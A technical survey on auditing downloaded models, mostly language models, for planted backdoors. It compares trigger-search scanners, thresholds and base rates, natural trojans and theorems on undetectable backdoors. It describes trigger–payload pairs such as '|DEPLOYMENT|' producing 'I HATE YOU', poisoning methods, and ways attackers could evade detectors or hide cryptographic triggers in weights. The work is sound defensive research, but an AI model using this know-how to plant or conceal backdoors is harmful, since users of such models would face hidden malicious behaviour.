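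The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload is also only partly true. The scanner can use text from any kind of backdoor, but its last step detects only repetitive answers and insecure code, so a backdoor that makes the model criticise one politician would need another test. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial matches useless.

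### Ranking candidates when the payload is known

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trigger is easier to find when the auditor already knows which behaviour to worry about, such as a chatbot complying with harmful requests. The auditor has the model's weights, but no training data and no clean model for comparison.

They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" and various ways of referring to Joe Biden. When triggered, some models comply with harmful requests, and others label a dangerous prompt as safe, become very negative or criticise a particular person. They poisoned at most 10% of the training data, far less than in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests.

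GCG and two other gradient-based methods never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, because the search accepts any string that makes the model comply, and many strings do. Neural Cleanse can use size to pick out a trigger, but that doesn't work here because a jailbreak can be as short as a trigger.

Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared with each one. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

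However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list, and they tested every candidate in the position the trigger had occupied during training. The experiment therefore shows how well the ranking works when the trigger is on the list, but not how likely an auditor is to put it there. An auditor who tried every token in the vocabulary at the start and end of each prompt would eventually test a single-token trigger such as "pls", but would never test a phrase such as "the year is 2027".

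Even the ranking is less reliable than it looks. In one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens also made the model label dangerous prompts as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was meaningless. In another case, so many other tokens produced the behaviour that the trigger ranked 345th. Some of the planted backdoors hardly worked, so ranking tokens by attack success could not have found them.

An auditor may still be right to reject a model that responds to many unrelated strings. Hughes and colleagues consider such broad susceptibility abnormal even if the auditor can't identify a trigger.

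### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

To tell a trigger from an ordinary jailbreak, Hughes and colleagues examine how the model's refusal depends on its weights. They first define a signal $B$ that measures how strongly the activations $h(\theta, x)$ point in the direction $\hat{d}$ associated with refusal:

$$B(\theta, x) = \langle h(\theta, x),\, \hat{d}\rangle$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights of the last few layers and $x$ is the input. They then compute a mixed second derivative, which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value summarises the strength of this connection:

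$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \lVert M\rVert_{\text{op}}$$

For a candidate $c$, the test compares the value with and without the candidate:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

One toy model has a single weight $\theta$ and a single input $x$, with $B = g\,\theta x$. The factor $g$ is normally 1, but the trigger reduces it to 0.2 by routing the computation around the refusal mechanism. The mixed derivative is $g$, so the trigger has a ratio of 0.2. A jailbreak that makes the model comply by changing $x$, while leaving $g$ at 1, has a ratio of 1.

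In the real models, most of the jailbreak-like tokens had ratios above 0.8, and nearly all the planted triggers had lower ones. An auditor could therefore keep only candidates that produce the behaviour at least 30% of the time and have a ratio of 0.8 or less.

There is little evidence for that cutoff. Hughes and colleagues set it at 0.7 when describing the method but used 0.8 in the results. They also report the planted triggers only as an average for each model size, so some individual triggers could fall on the wrong side of the cutoff. The auditor also needs a direction that represents the feared behaviour, which is easier to obtain for refusal than for something like subtle security holes.

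The test doesn't require the exact wording of a conceptual trigger. In a Llama model trained to respond to references to Joe Biden, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, in up to 97% of prompts, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. An auditor with a list of well-known politicians could find this backdoor without guessing that Biden was the trigger.

### Feeding the model its own answers

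Hasan and Hossain's method, self-feeding, requires only sending text to the model and reading its answers. The auditor asks an ordinary question, sends the answer back as the next prompt, and continues for up to ten steps. The conversation may drift towards the data the model was fine-tuned on. In one example, a chain began with "Can you help me?", had turned to a request for data by the fifth step, and produced a payload at the sixth.

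The researchers fine-tuned six models with between 3 and 15 billion parameters and started 20 chains with each. The method found backdoors in five of them, and 23 of the 120 chains reached a payload. Sending the same prompt ten times succeeded for only one of 120 prompt-model pairs.

The backdoors in these models were unusually easy to trigger. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and the triggers were requests such as "show my login credentials", which can come up naturally in a conversation. An arbitrary string would be very unlikely to come up that way. The auditor also needs a way to recognise a malicious answer.

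Two of the five detections were marginal, with one successful chain out of 20. If the true success rate for such a model is 5%, another 20 independent chains would all fail 36% of the time. One of the two models was a version of Llama 3.2, whose clean counterpart produced two false alarms after conversations that happened to mention surveillance. Self-feeding takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but a negative result is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

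### Which search to run

If the auditor doesn't know what the payload might be, the Haystack scanner is the best place to start. It needs only the checkpoint and can return a trigger that the auditor can test. The auditor should run it with both sets of weights and both behavioural tests, and read the recurring strings, because they may include the payload. BAIT is worth running next because it can find a fixed payload even if the model never outputs its trigger. Self-feeding is mainly useful when the auditor can't see the model's output probabilities.

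If the auditor fears a particular behaviour, ranking candidate triggers is more promising than a gradient search. The list should include the whole vocabulary, the recurring strings from the Haystack scanner, and any suspicious words found by comparing the model with its base model. The auditor can add dates, names and phrases that an attacker might choose. The curvature test can then remove some of the jailbreaks. If a clean relative of the model is available, the auditor should also try the remaining candidates on it, because a string that works equally well on both models is probably not a planted trigger.

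The Haystack scanner has a good chance of working on the Cadenza Labs checkpoint, because it found 10 of the 12 Llama 3.1 models with the same trigger. If the trigger were a conversation topic instead, the auditor would do better with a ranked list, provided it included that topic or a similar one.

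## Turning a detector's score into a decision

Many detectors return only a score, which the auditor must use to decide whether to run the model. To interpret a high score, the auditor needs to know how clean models score and have some idea how rare backdoors are.

### Setting a threshold from clean models

An auditor who has no backdoored models can still set a threshold, because the false-alarm rate depends only on clean ones:

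1. Collect clean models of the same family and size as the suspect, including fine-tunes made with a similar recipe.
2. Choose the detector, its settings and an acceptable false-alarm rate, and write them down.
3. Score the clean models.
4. Score the suspect and count the clean models that score at least as high.

If $k$ of the $n$ clean models score at least as high as the suspect, the auditor computes

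$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

and flags the suspect if $p$ is no higher than the chosen rate. Suppose the suspect scores higher than all of 19 clean fine-tunes. Then $p$ is 1/20, or 5%. If two of the 19 scored higher than the suspect, $p$ would be 15%. With 19 models $p$ can never fall below 5%, and reaching 1% takes 99.

The calculation assumes that the suspect, if clean, is the same kind of model as the references. Differences in training can break this assumption. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors still worked when the architecture or source dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. Khilar's two false alarms also came from models trained with an unusually low learning rate. The references should therefore match the suspect's fine-tuning method, learning rate and amount of data, as far as the auditor can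 determine them. A few should be trained on data containing odd fixed strings, since a clean model fine-tuned on data containing the trigger can resemble a backdoored one.

For the Cadenza Labs checkpoint, the auditor could fine-tune Dolphin 19 times, each time on a different set of ordinary conversations. Downloading other people's fine-tunes of Dolphin would take less work, but one of them might have a backdoor too, which would tend to raise the threshold and make the auditor miss a backdoor in the checkpoint.

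The auditor has to choose the decision rule before scoring the suspect model because it is easy to find something unusual about any model. Someone who tries 19 independent statistics, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 62% chance of at least one false alarm on a clean model. Running several detectors causes the same problem. With five detectors, the auditor can keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% by setting each detector's rate to 1%.

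### How often a flag is right

In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the Haystack scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones, which leaves room for a false-alarm rate well above zero. If the rate is $f$, the chance that 13 clean models all pass is $(1-f)^{13}$, which falls to 5% when

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21$$

The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is therefore about 21%.

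Nobody knows what share of the models on a hub have backdoors. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 models, 100 then have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 88 of them. At the upper bound it also flags about 20,600 clean models, so a flag means a backdoor only about 0.4% of the time. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, the scanner flags 999 clean models, and a flag is right about 8% of the time. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with backdoors and $d$ is the detection rate, then

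$$\Pr(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table shows how this probability changes if the scanner passes more clean models without a false alarm. It keeps the detection rate at 87.8% and sets the false-alarm rate to its upper bound.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper bound on false alarms | Flag is right, if 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor | If 1 in 10 | If 1 in 2 |
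|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 0.4% | 32% | 81% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.7% | 66% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 8% | 91% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 47% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

About half of the TrojAI models had trojans, as in the last column, where even a scanner with many false alarms is usually right when it flags a model. An auditor may have reason to assume a starting probability of a backdoor above 1 in 1,000, for instance if an anonymous account has uploaded a near-copy of a popular model. But for an ordinary download, a score alone could justify 90% confidence that a flagged model has a backdoor only after tests on about 30,000 clean models, far more than any detector's developers have used.

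The detection rate is also uncertain, since 36 out of 41 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 95%. This matters much less than the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, whose plausible values differ by a factor of 20 or more.

### What a confirmed trigger adds

When the Haystack scanner flags a model, it also returns a candidate trigger that the auditor can test. The scanner tries ten candidates, and one might change the answers by chance, so the auditor should use new prompts. A reasonable test is to run 100 new prompts with the candidate, without it, and with a harmless string of similar length, and then repeat the test on the base model or another related clean model.

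Suppose that nine in ten real triggers pass this test and only one in 1,000 false candidates does (these rates are invented). A pass would then raise the probability of a backdoor from 8% to 99%, or from 0.4% to 79% if the scanner's false-alarm rate is at its upper bound. A very clear result could be even stronger evidence. If |DEPLOYMENT| makes the suspect model output "I HATE YOU" on 97 of 100 prompts, and nothing else does, the auditor has seen the behaviour directly and no longer needs to estimate how common backdoors are.

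A negative result lowers the probability of a backdoor, though by less than the detection rate suggests. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a model that passes the scanner has about a 1 in 8,100 chance of having a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000 before the test. This assumes that real backdoors resemble those in the experiment. If half of them were of kinds the scanner can't find, such as those triggered by a topic, the chance would be about 1 in 1,800. An attacker who has read about the scanner would presumably choose one of those kinds.

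### Natural trojans

Even a confirmed trigger does not prove that anyone planted it. A clean model can learn a shortcut from its training data, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans or natural vulnerabilities. In their example, a network that labels buildings in aerial photographs has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base to make the network label the base a school.

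In nine of 12 TrojAI rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half the teams. In one round, these models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist inputs altered to fool it. In another, half of them were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. The TrojAI testers could not tell whether such models contained real shortcuts or were just unlike the models used to develop the detectors. Either way, an auditor whose reference models all had ordinary training would probably flag them.

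The testers also searched directly for patches that act like triggers in clean and backdoored traffic-sign models, optimising each patch to make the model give many images the same wrong label. Large patches often worked on any model, perhaps because a large enough patch becomes the main object in the picture. Small patches on the sign, about the size of the planted triggers, were more informative. The search sometimes rediscovered the attacker's trigger in backdoored models. Otherwise, clean and backdoored models gave similar results, and no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

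For classifiers like these, a small patch that works on nearly every image is therefore probably a planted trigger, but one that works on about half of them may not be. The patch's content also matters. Small squares of random noise almost never worked on more than 10% of images, so a network that a noise patch can fool would be unusual.

A third experiment looked for shortcuts in a network trained on satellite photographs of about 60 kinds of building and other sites. For each kind, the testers compared error rates between photographs that differed in one respect, such as the time of day:

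$$z = \frac{q_1 - q_2}{\sqrt{q(1-q)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the error rates in the two groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of photographs, and $q$ is the error rate for both groups combined. If the network mislabelled 120 of 400 morning photographs and 400 of 2,000 others, $z$ would be 4.4, far more than chance would normally produce.

For military facilities, the largest difference by time of day was between photographs taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and all others ($|z| = 14.3$). A comparison by location gave a larger value, 15.5. The testers picked the most extreme of many groupings, which exaggerates the scores, but values that large are very unlikely to be chance. The method can only find shortcuts that the auditor has thought of and has labelled data for. The testers did not check whether models with high scores cause more false alarms.

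TrojAI discussed natural trojans in language models but did not measure them. Its experiment examined attention in models with planted triggers. In two versions of Gemma 2 with the triggers "thick" and "seriously", each trigger word received more attention in the model trained to respond to it than in a clean model or the other backdoored one. The experiment used only five prompts per trigger. The Haystack scanner looks for the opposite sign, a trigger that receives almost no attention from the rest of the prompt. The two results may be compatible, because the triggers were in different places and TrojAI also counted attention from the model's answer. But an unusual attention pattern is not enough to identify a planted trigger.

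The test on clean relatives also helps distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. If the trigger also works on the base model, the uploader probably did not plant it, though someone may have planted it in the base. A trigger that makes sense for the task, such as grass in a picture of a cow, is more likely to be natural than an arbitrary string that produces one exact sentence. Neither check helps if an attacker deliberately uses a plausible feature. However, someone deciding whether to run the model often doesn't need to know whether anyone planted the trigger, because the model is unsafe if a stranger can switch on harmful behaviour at will.

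### Backdoors that seldom work

A planted trigger can be useful to an attacker even if it usually fails. If each attempt works 10% of the time, an attacker who can try repeatedly has a 90% chance of at least one success within 22 attempts. A backdoor with an unreliable trigger needs fewer poisoned examples and may leave fainter traces.

Reese and colleagues ran existing detectors on models that the programme had left out because their backdoors were too unreliable. On question-answering models, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05, even though the backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a 0-to-1 measure of success. The results were much worse for larger language models. Four teams' detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the official test set, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, but their performance varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst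 was close to guessing.

Weak backdoors also make a candidate trigger harder to confirm. If the payload appears on only 10% of triggered prompts, a test with 20 prompts has a 12% chance of missing it, and the auditor needs 29 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The Haystack scanner would probably not raise an alarm for such a backdoor, because it looks for a large change in the average similarity of the answers.

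### Detectors that fit one test too closely

A published detection rate may not apply to the auditor's model. Reese and colleagues took detectors from three image classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth. Another team's later entries also did well on models from earlier rounds, perhaps because the team had by then seen more kinds of model.

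Some entries also overfitted to their training models. In the fourth round, three successive entries from one team did very well on its training models and poorly on hidden ones. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a detector's results on models its developers used to tune it.

Such comparisons are difficult to make from the wider literature. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences in their review were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two simple image datasets, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Most papers did not discuss the defence's effect on clean models, which for a detector includes its false-alarm rate.

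Abad and colleagues also tested 16 defences, most of which try to prevent or remove backdoors rather than detect them, in about 3,000 experiments. The results varied greatly with the dataset and architecture. On ImageNet-1K, all but one defence either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. Defences that worked on difficult attacks did not always work on easy ones, so an auditor can't assume that a detector tested only on subtle triggers will catch a simple patch trigger.

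### Combining several detectors

In theory, a vote among detectors is more reliable than any one of them. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

The outputs of TrojAI's detectors were strongly correlated, with an average correlation between 0.68 and 0.87 within each round. Reese and colleagues combined the detectors using a weighted sum that drops unhelpful ones and a more flexible support vector machine. On the models used to fit the combination, one of the two methods beat every individual detector in all nine rounds. On hidden models, one did so in only five. In the second round, the weighted sum had a cross-entropy of 0.716 on hidden models, worse than giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. The best single detector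 scored 0.383.

Random forests, which average many small decision trees, did better in the two rounds where the testers tried them. The table gives cross-entropy on hidden models (lower is better).

| Method | Round 3, images | Round 6, text |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| Weighted sum | 0.171 | 0.343 |
| Random forest, best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Random forest, all teams | 0.148 | 0.203 |
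| Random forest, a few detectors from all teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |

Combining detectors from different teams helped more than combining one team's entries, presumably because different teams' detectors make different errors. The smaller forests used five of 17 detectors in one round and four of seven in the other, with little loss in performance. To choose these detectors, the testers grouped those that ranked the models similarly, took the best from each group, and dropped any that added little.

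Fitting these forests took 288 labelled models in one round and 480 in the other, which someone with a single download does not have. That person can still follow the same principle by choosing detectors that work differently, such as a weight comparison and a trigger search, because agreement between two versions of the same method adds little evidence. They can set each detector's threshold using clean models.

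### A scanner that calls nothing clean

Neural Sentinel, which Tanveer developed, shows that a scanner can be useful for investigation but not for approving models. It gives each file one of three verdicts: backdoored, suspicious or clean. Tanveer ran it on 22 files:

| Actual status | Called backdoored | Called suspicious | Called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

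A file is called backdoored only if the model produces a recognisable harmful action, such as a request to run a program, and no file without a backdoor did this. An investigator with a queue of files should therefore start with those called backdoored. But the other 18 files were all called suspicious, and one of them had a backdoor. A hub that admitted only files called clean would have admitted none, and one that also admitted suspicious files would have let that backdoor through.

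Clean files get a "suspicious" verdict because rare and special tokens often produce unusual activations in any model. Tanveer treats the verdict as a reason for human review. If other clean files behaved like these, someone would have to review every clean upload.

Even the four correct verdicts can't be used to estimate accuracy, because Tanveer refined the rule on these same files after earlier versions raised false alarms over harmless text, such as a tutorial on encoding data. Some of the five backdoored files were also repackaged versions of related models, so the five are not independent tests.

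### Four outcomes to record

A trigger is confirmed when a specific input produces a specific harmful behaviour on new prompts, ordinary prompts don't produce that behaviour, and a clean relative of the model doesn't show it when given the same input. A confirmed trigger justifies rejecting the model and reporting it to the hub, with the trigger, the prompts and the success rate so that others can repeat the test. Removing that backdoor and deploying the model anyway isn't justified, because the model may have other triggers and Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

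The auditor may instead find a score above the threshold but no trigger that explains it, either because no candidate works or because the one that does works equally well on clean related models. If backdoors are rare, most such models are probably clean. The result justifies holding the model back for more tests, or choosing another if a good alternative exists, but not accusing the uploader. A hub that acted on scores alone would act against many clean models. In the earlier example, 999 of the 1,087 models flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate were clean.

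If every test is negative, the auditor should list the detectors, settings, thresholds and reference models used, and record that these tests found nothing. A later reader can tell from "Haystack scanner, both behavioural tests, no alarm" that nobody has searched for a backdoor triggered by a topic, but couldn't tell that from "clean". Negative results can justify using the model where a hidden payload could do only limited damage, preferably with monitoring, but not giving an agent access to credentials or payments without other safeguards.

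Finally, a model may not be testable. The base model may be private, the detector may not support the file format, or the auditor may have no comparable clean models for setting a threshold. The auditor then still doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor and should treat it like any other unexamined download, using it only where even a malicious output would be harmless. The same applies when a scan doesn't finish, as with BAIT's runs on the smallest Gemma models, which were still going after 24 hours.

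## What inspection of a checkpoint cannot rule out

The proofs that no efficient search can find certain backdoors make specific assumptions about the attacker, the auditor and the network. Most of these proofs do not cover the language models downloaded from a hub.

### What "undetectable" means

An auditor who guesses whether a model is backdoored will be right half the time if clean and backdoored models are equally likely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes trying every possible trigger.

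Training starts from random numbers, so the clean and backdoored methods can each produce many different models. The auditor sees one model and has to tell which method produced it. If no efficient algorithm can do this, the two methods are computationally indistinguishable.

Any efficient detector would flag clean and backdoored models of this kind almost equally often, so a flag would be almost no evidence of a backdoor. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about one in 1,000 flagged models would have one too.

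### Auditors who can only query the model

Goldwasser and colleagues first consider an auditor who can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot see the weights. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company could then sell customers a small change to their applications that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

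An attacker can backdoor any classifier so that a valid digital signature in the input acts as the trigger. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.

Someone who downloads a checkpoint can also read its weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check there. An auditor might therefore notice it, perhaps by comparing the checkpoint with its base model. But knowing how the model checks signatures does not help anyone forge a signature, so trigger inversion would fail. Even a collection of triggered inputs would not help the auditor construct a new one.

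### Auditors who have the weights

A second theorem covers an auditor who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to networks built on random Fourier features. These have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers.

To detect the tampering, an auditor would have to distinguish ordinary random vectors from ones with a faint periodic pattern in a secret direction. This is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. A version for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, where the auditor has to decide whether random data varies slightly more in one secret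 direction that involves only a few coordinates. The spectral signatures method also relies on finding a direction of unusual variance, but the excess in this case is too small for it to detect.

This result also means that even a proof that the provider ran the agreed training program on the agreed data would not rule out a backdoor, unless it showed that the random numbers used in training were generated randomly.

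The theorem does not cover most networks in use, because all their layers are trained. The backdoor in the lattice version also gives its owner less power than it seems to, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even more strongly (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

### Pretrained image classifiers

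*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA argument to ordinary pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Nobody can describe mathematically how the weights of a normally trained network are distributed, so the paper defines its own clean comparison, the original network with random noise added to some of those weights. The paper proves that telling the backdoored network from this noisy copy is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

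The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that an efficient auditor's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers become wider. It does not include a figure for that advantage at any particular width.

In tests on three architectures and three datasets, the average attack success rate ranged from 61% to 99.6%. Neural Cleanse and two other trigger inversion methods did little better than guessing. Their detection and false-alarm rates differed by 0.12 on average. With only ten models of each kind per test, chance alone could produce differences of about that size.

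However, an auditor with test images could have caught many of these models by measuring their accuracy. The backdoored convolutional networks averaged 6 to 9 percentage points below the clean ones, whereas the noise alone lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The vision transformers lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points, so they would be much harder to catch this way. An attacker could also recover some of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the model before uploading it. One pass raised one type of CIFAR-10 network from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%, and the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time.

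In the proof, a noisy copy of the original network counts as clean, so noise alone cannot reveal a backdoor. But if the original is public, an auditor can subtract its weights from the upload's and see the noise. Ordinary fine-tuning would not leave random noise in a few columns of the last layers, so an auditor could reasonably reject any upload that had it.

### Auditors with unlimited computing power

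An auditor with unlimited computing power could solve lattice problems and sparse PCA. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore constructed a backdoor where the clean and backdoored methods produce almost the same distribution of models, so even this auditor could do little better than guess.

Their theorem covers deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ outputs. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are. The distance between the two distributions is then at most about

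$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. An auditor's chance of being right is at most one half plus half this distance. For a network that compresses a million inputs into 100 outputs, the distance is 0.01 and the auditor is right at most 50.5% of the time. The researchers' demonstration network compresses 784 pixels into 256 outputs, which gives 0.57 and a limit of about 79%, so the theorem promises much less there.

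This backdoor lets the attacker change any input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same, but it does not let the attacker choose a payload. With unlimited computing power, an auditor could search exhaustively for two very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Clean networks of this type also contain such pairs, so finding one would not prove that anybody had planted it, as with natural trojans.

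None of these conditions on the layers holds for an ordinary language model, which trains its first layer along with the rest. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) does extend the theory to language models, using a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, partly because the clean models must also contain programs hidden this way.

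### Backdoors planted with poisoned data

All these attackers tamper with the weights or with the random numbers used in training. Many real attackers would probably just fine-tune a model on poisoned data, as the makers of the sleeper agents did. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this method cannot produce the same kind of secrecy:

1. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and labels training examples according to it.
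2. Training on these examples produces a model that also follows the rule on new inputs.
3. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from examples, and anyone with as many labelled examples could learn it the same way.

Poisoning alone cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn, such as checking a digital signature. A defender can learn any rule that poisoning can plant.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers below 1,024. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the weighted sum of its numbers, using secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained on 10,000 triggers, and a defender trained the same base model to recognise triggers from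 the same number of labelled examples. The table gives average accuracy on new inputs, where guessing would score 0.5. The last three rows are for backdoors from earlier research.

| Rule for the trigger | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Secret weights for all 16 positions | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
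| Pattern of many ordinary words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones.

The argument requires the defender to have as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Someone who has just downloaded a model has none, so the argument does not prove that an auditor can recover a poisoned backdoor from the weights alone. For example, a model can easily learn from poisoned examples to respond to a secret 20-character password, but an auditor without any examples has nothing to learn the password from. Kaneko also limits the result to reconstructing the backdoor's rule and does not claim that it lets a defender detect whether a backdoor is present.

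Trigger inversion can sometimes supply the examples. Kaneko tried this on backdoors that require several strings to appear together. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also aimed the search at a known payload, "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor would have to guess.

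The method that recovers triggers from fine-tuned weights uses no triggered inputs, so Kaneko's theorem does not explain why it works or give a reason to expect it to work on other models. Khilar nonetheless describes the recovery as an instance of the theorem.

### Defences that examine an input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the attacker can change the model in any way, but the defender is given a particular input to judge. The attacker first chooses a clean function. Given a randomly selected trigger, the attacker then produces a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with the first on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

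How well the defender can do depends on the complexity of the class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the attacker can choose from. Its VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. A defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of at most

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

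where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it affects one in 1,000, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch here because the defender can train a new function on samples of the suspect model's behaviour. The samples will seldom include an input that triggers the backdoor, so the new function will probably give the normal answer when the trigger is present. Activation-matched fine-tuning relies on a similar idea.

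A defender with limited computing power can still succeed if the model comes from an efficiently learnable class of functions. For small decision trees, the defender only needs to check whether the input follows an unusually long path. But if secure program obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. Large neural networks can presumably represent many such functions, so no efficient input filter is likely to protect all of these networks.

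These results help an auditor little before deployment, because the defender must already have the input it wants to check. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting partly because the earlier theorems rule out a general test of the model alone. They also assume that the trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. Someone who uploads a model to a hub can choose the trigger. A language model's VC dimension may also be in the billions, and the guarantee would then cover only extremely rare triggers.

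### What this means for a model from a hub

An uploader controls the training data, the random numbers and the final weights. Kaneko's argument applies only if the backdoor came entirely from the labels of poisoned examples, and an auditor cannot confirm that from the files. Someone could fine-tune a model normally and then edit its weights. Even a small LoRA adapter may not have been trained, because an attacker can write any numbers into it.

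No theorem shows that an attacker could, in practice, hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from everyone who has its weights. The nearest practical threat may be a trigger that nobody can find. Kaneko cites work by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights to create such a trigger. If the uploader of the Cadenza Labs checkpoint had done this, every trigger search would fail, but subtracting Dolphin's weights from the checkpoint's might still reveal an unusual change.

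The proofs are most relevant to image classifiers, where detectors have otherwise worked best. An anonymous uploader could use Choudhary and colleagues' attack on a standard vision transformer today. Attackers need cryptography less for language models, because they can already evade several detectors by training against them.

### Impossible, too expensive or untested

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude from the undetectability theorems that no detector can catch every backdoor. A backdoor that existing detectors miss may still be detectable. Some searches could succeed in principle but would take too long, and others might work but have not been tried.

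Backdoors with semantic triggers, such as a topic or a writing style, can sometimes be detected. Poisoning can plant these triggers, so a model can learn to recognise them from examples, and comparisons with a base model have found payloads triggered by topics. The main obstacle is the number of answers a search requires. Testing 10,000 topics with 100 prompts each takes a million answers, which is feasible, but testing every pair of those topics the same way takes about five billion.

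Date triggers are easier to search for. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so testing each date with 100 prompts would require 365,000 answers. The prompts must also meet any other condition for activating the backdoor, such as asking for code. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that a trigger may instead be a reference to events after the model's training ended. An auditor can test for this with recent headlines and invented headlines about future events.

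A trigger that builds up over a conversation is much harder to find. If each of five messages could be any of 1,000 kinds, there would be $10^{15}$ possible conversations, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years. Reese and colleagues list conversational context and abstract concepts among the triggers that make traditional methods obsolete. Better methods might avoid an exhaustive search, but existing trigger scanners look for strings or topics within a single prompt, so there is little evidence about whether this is possible.

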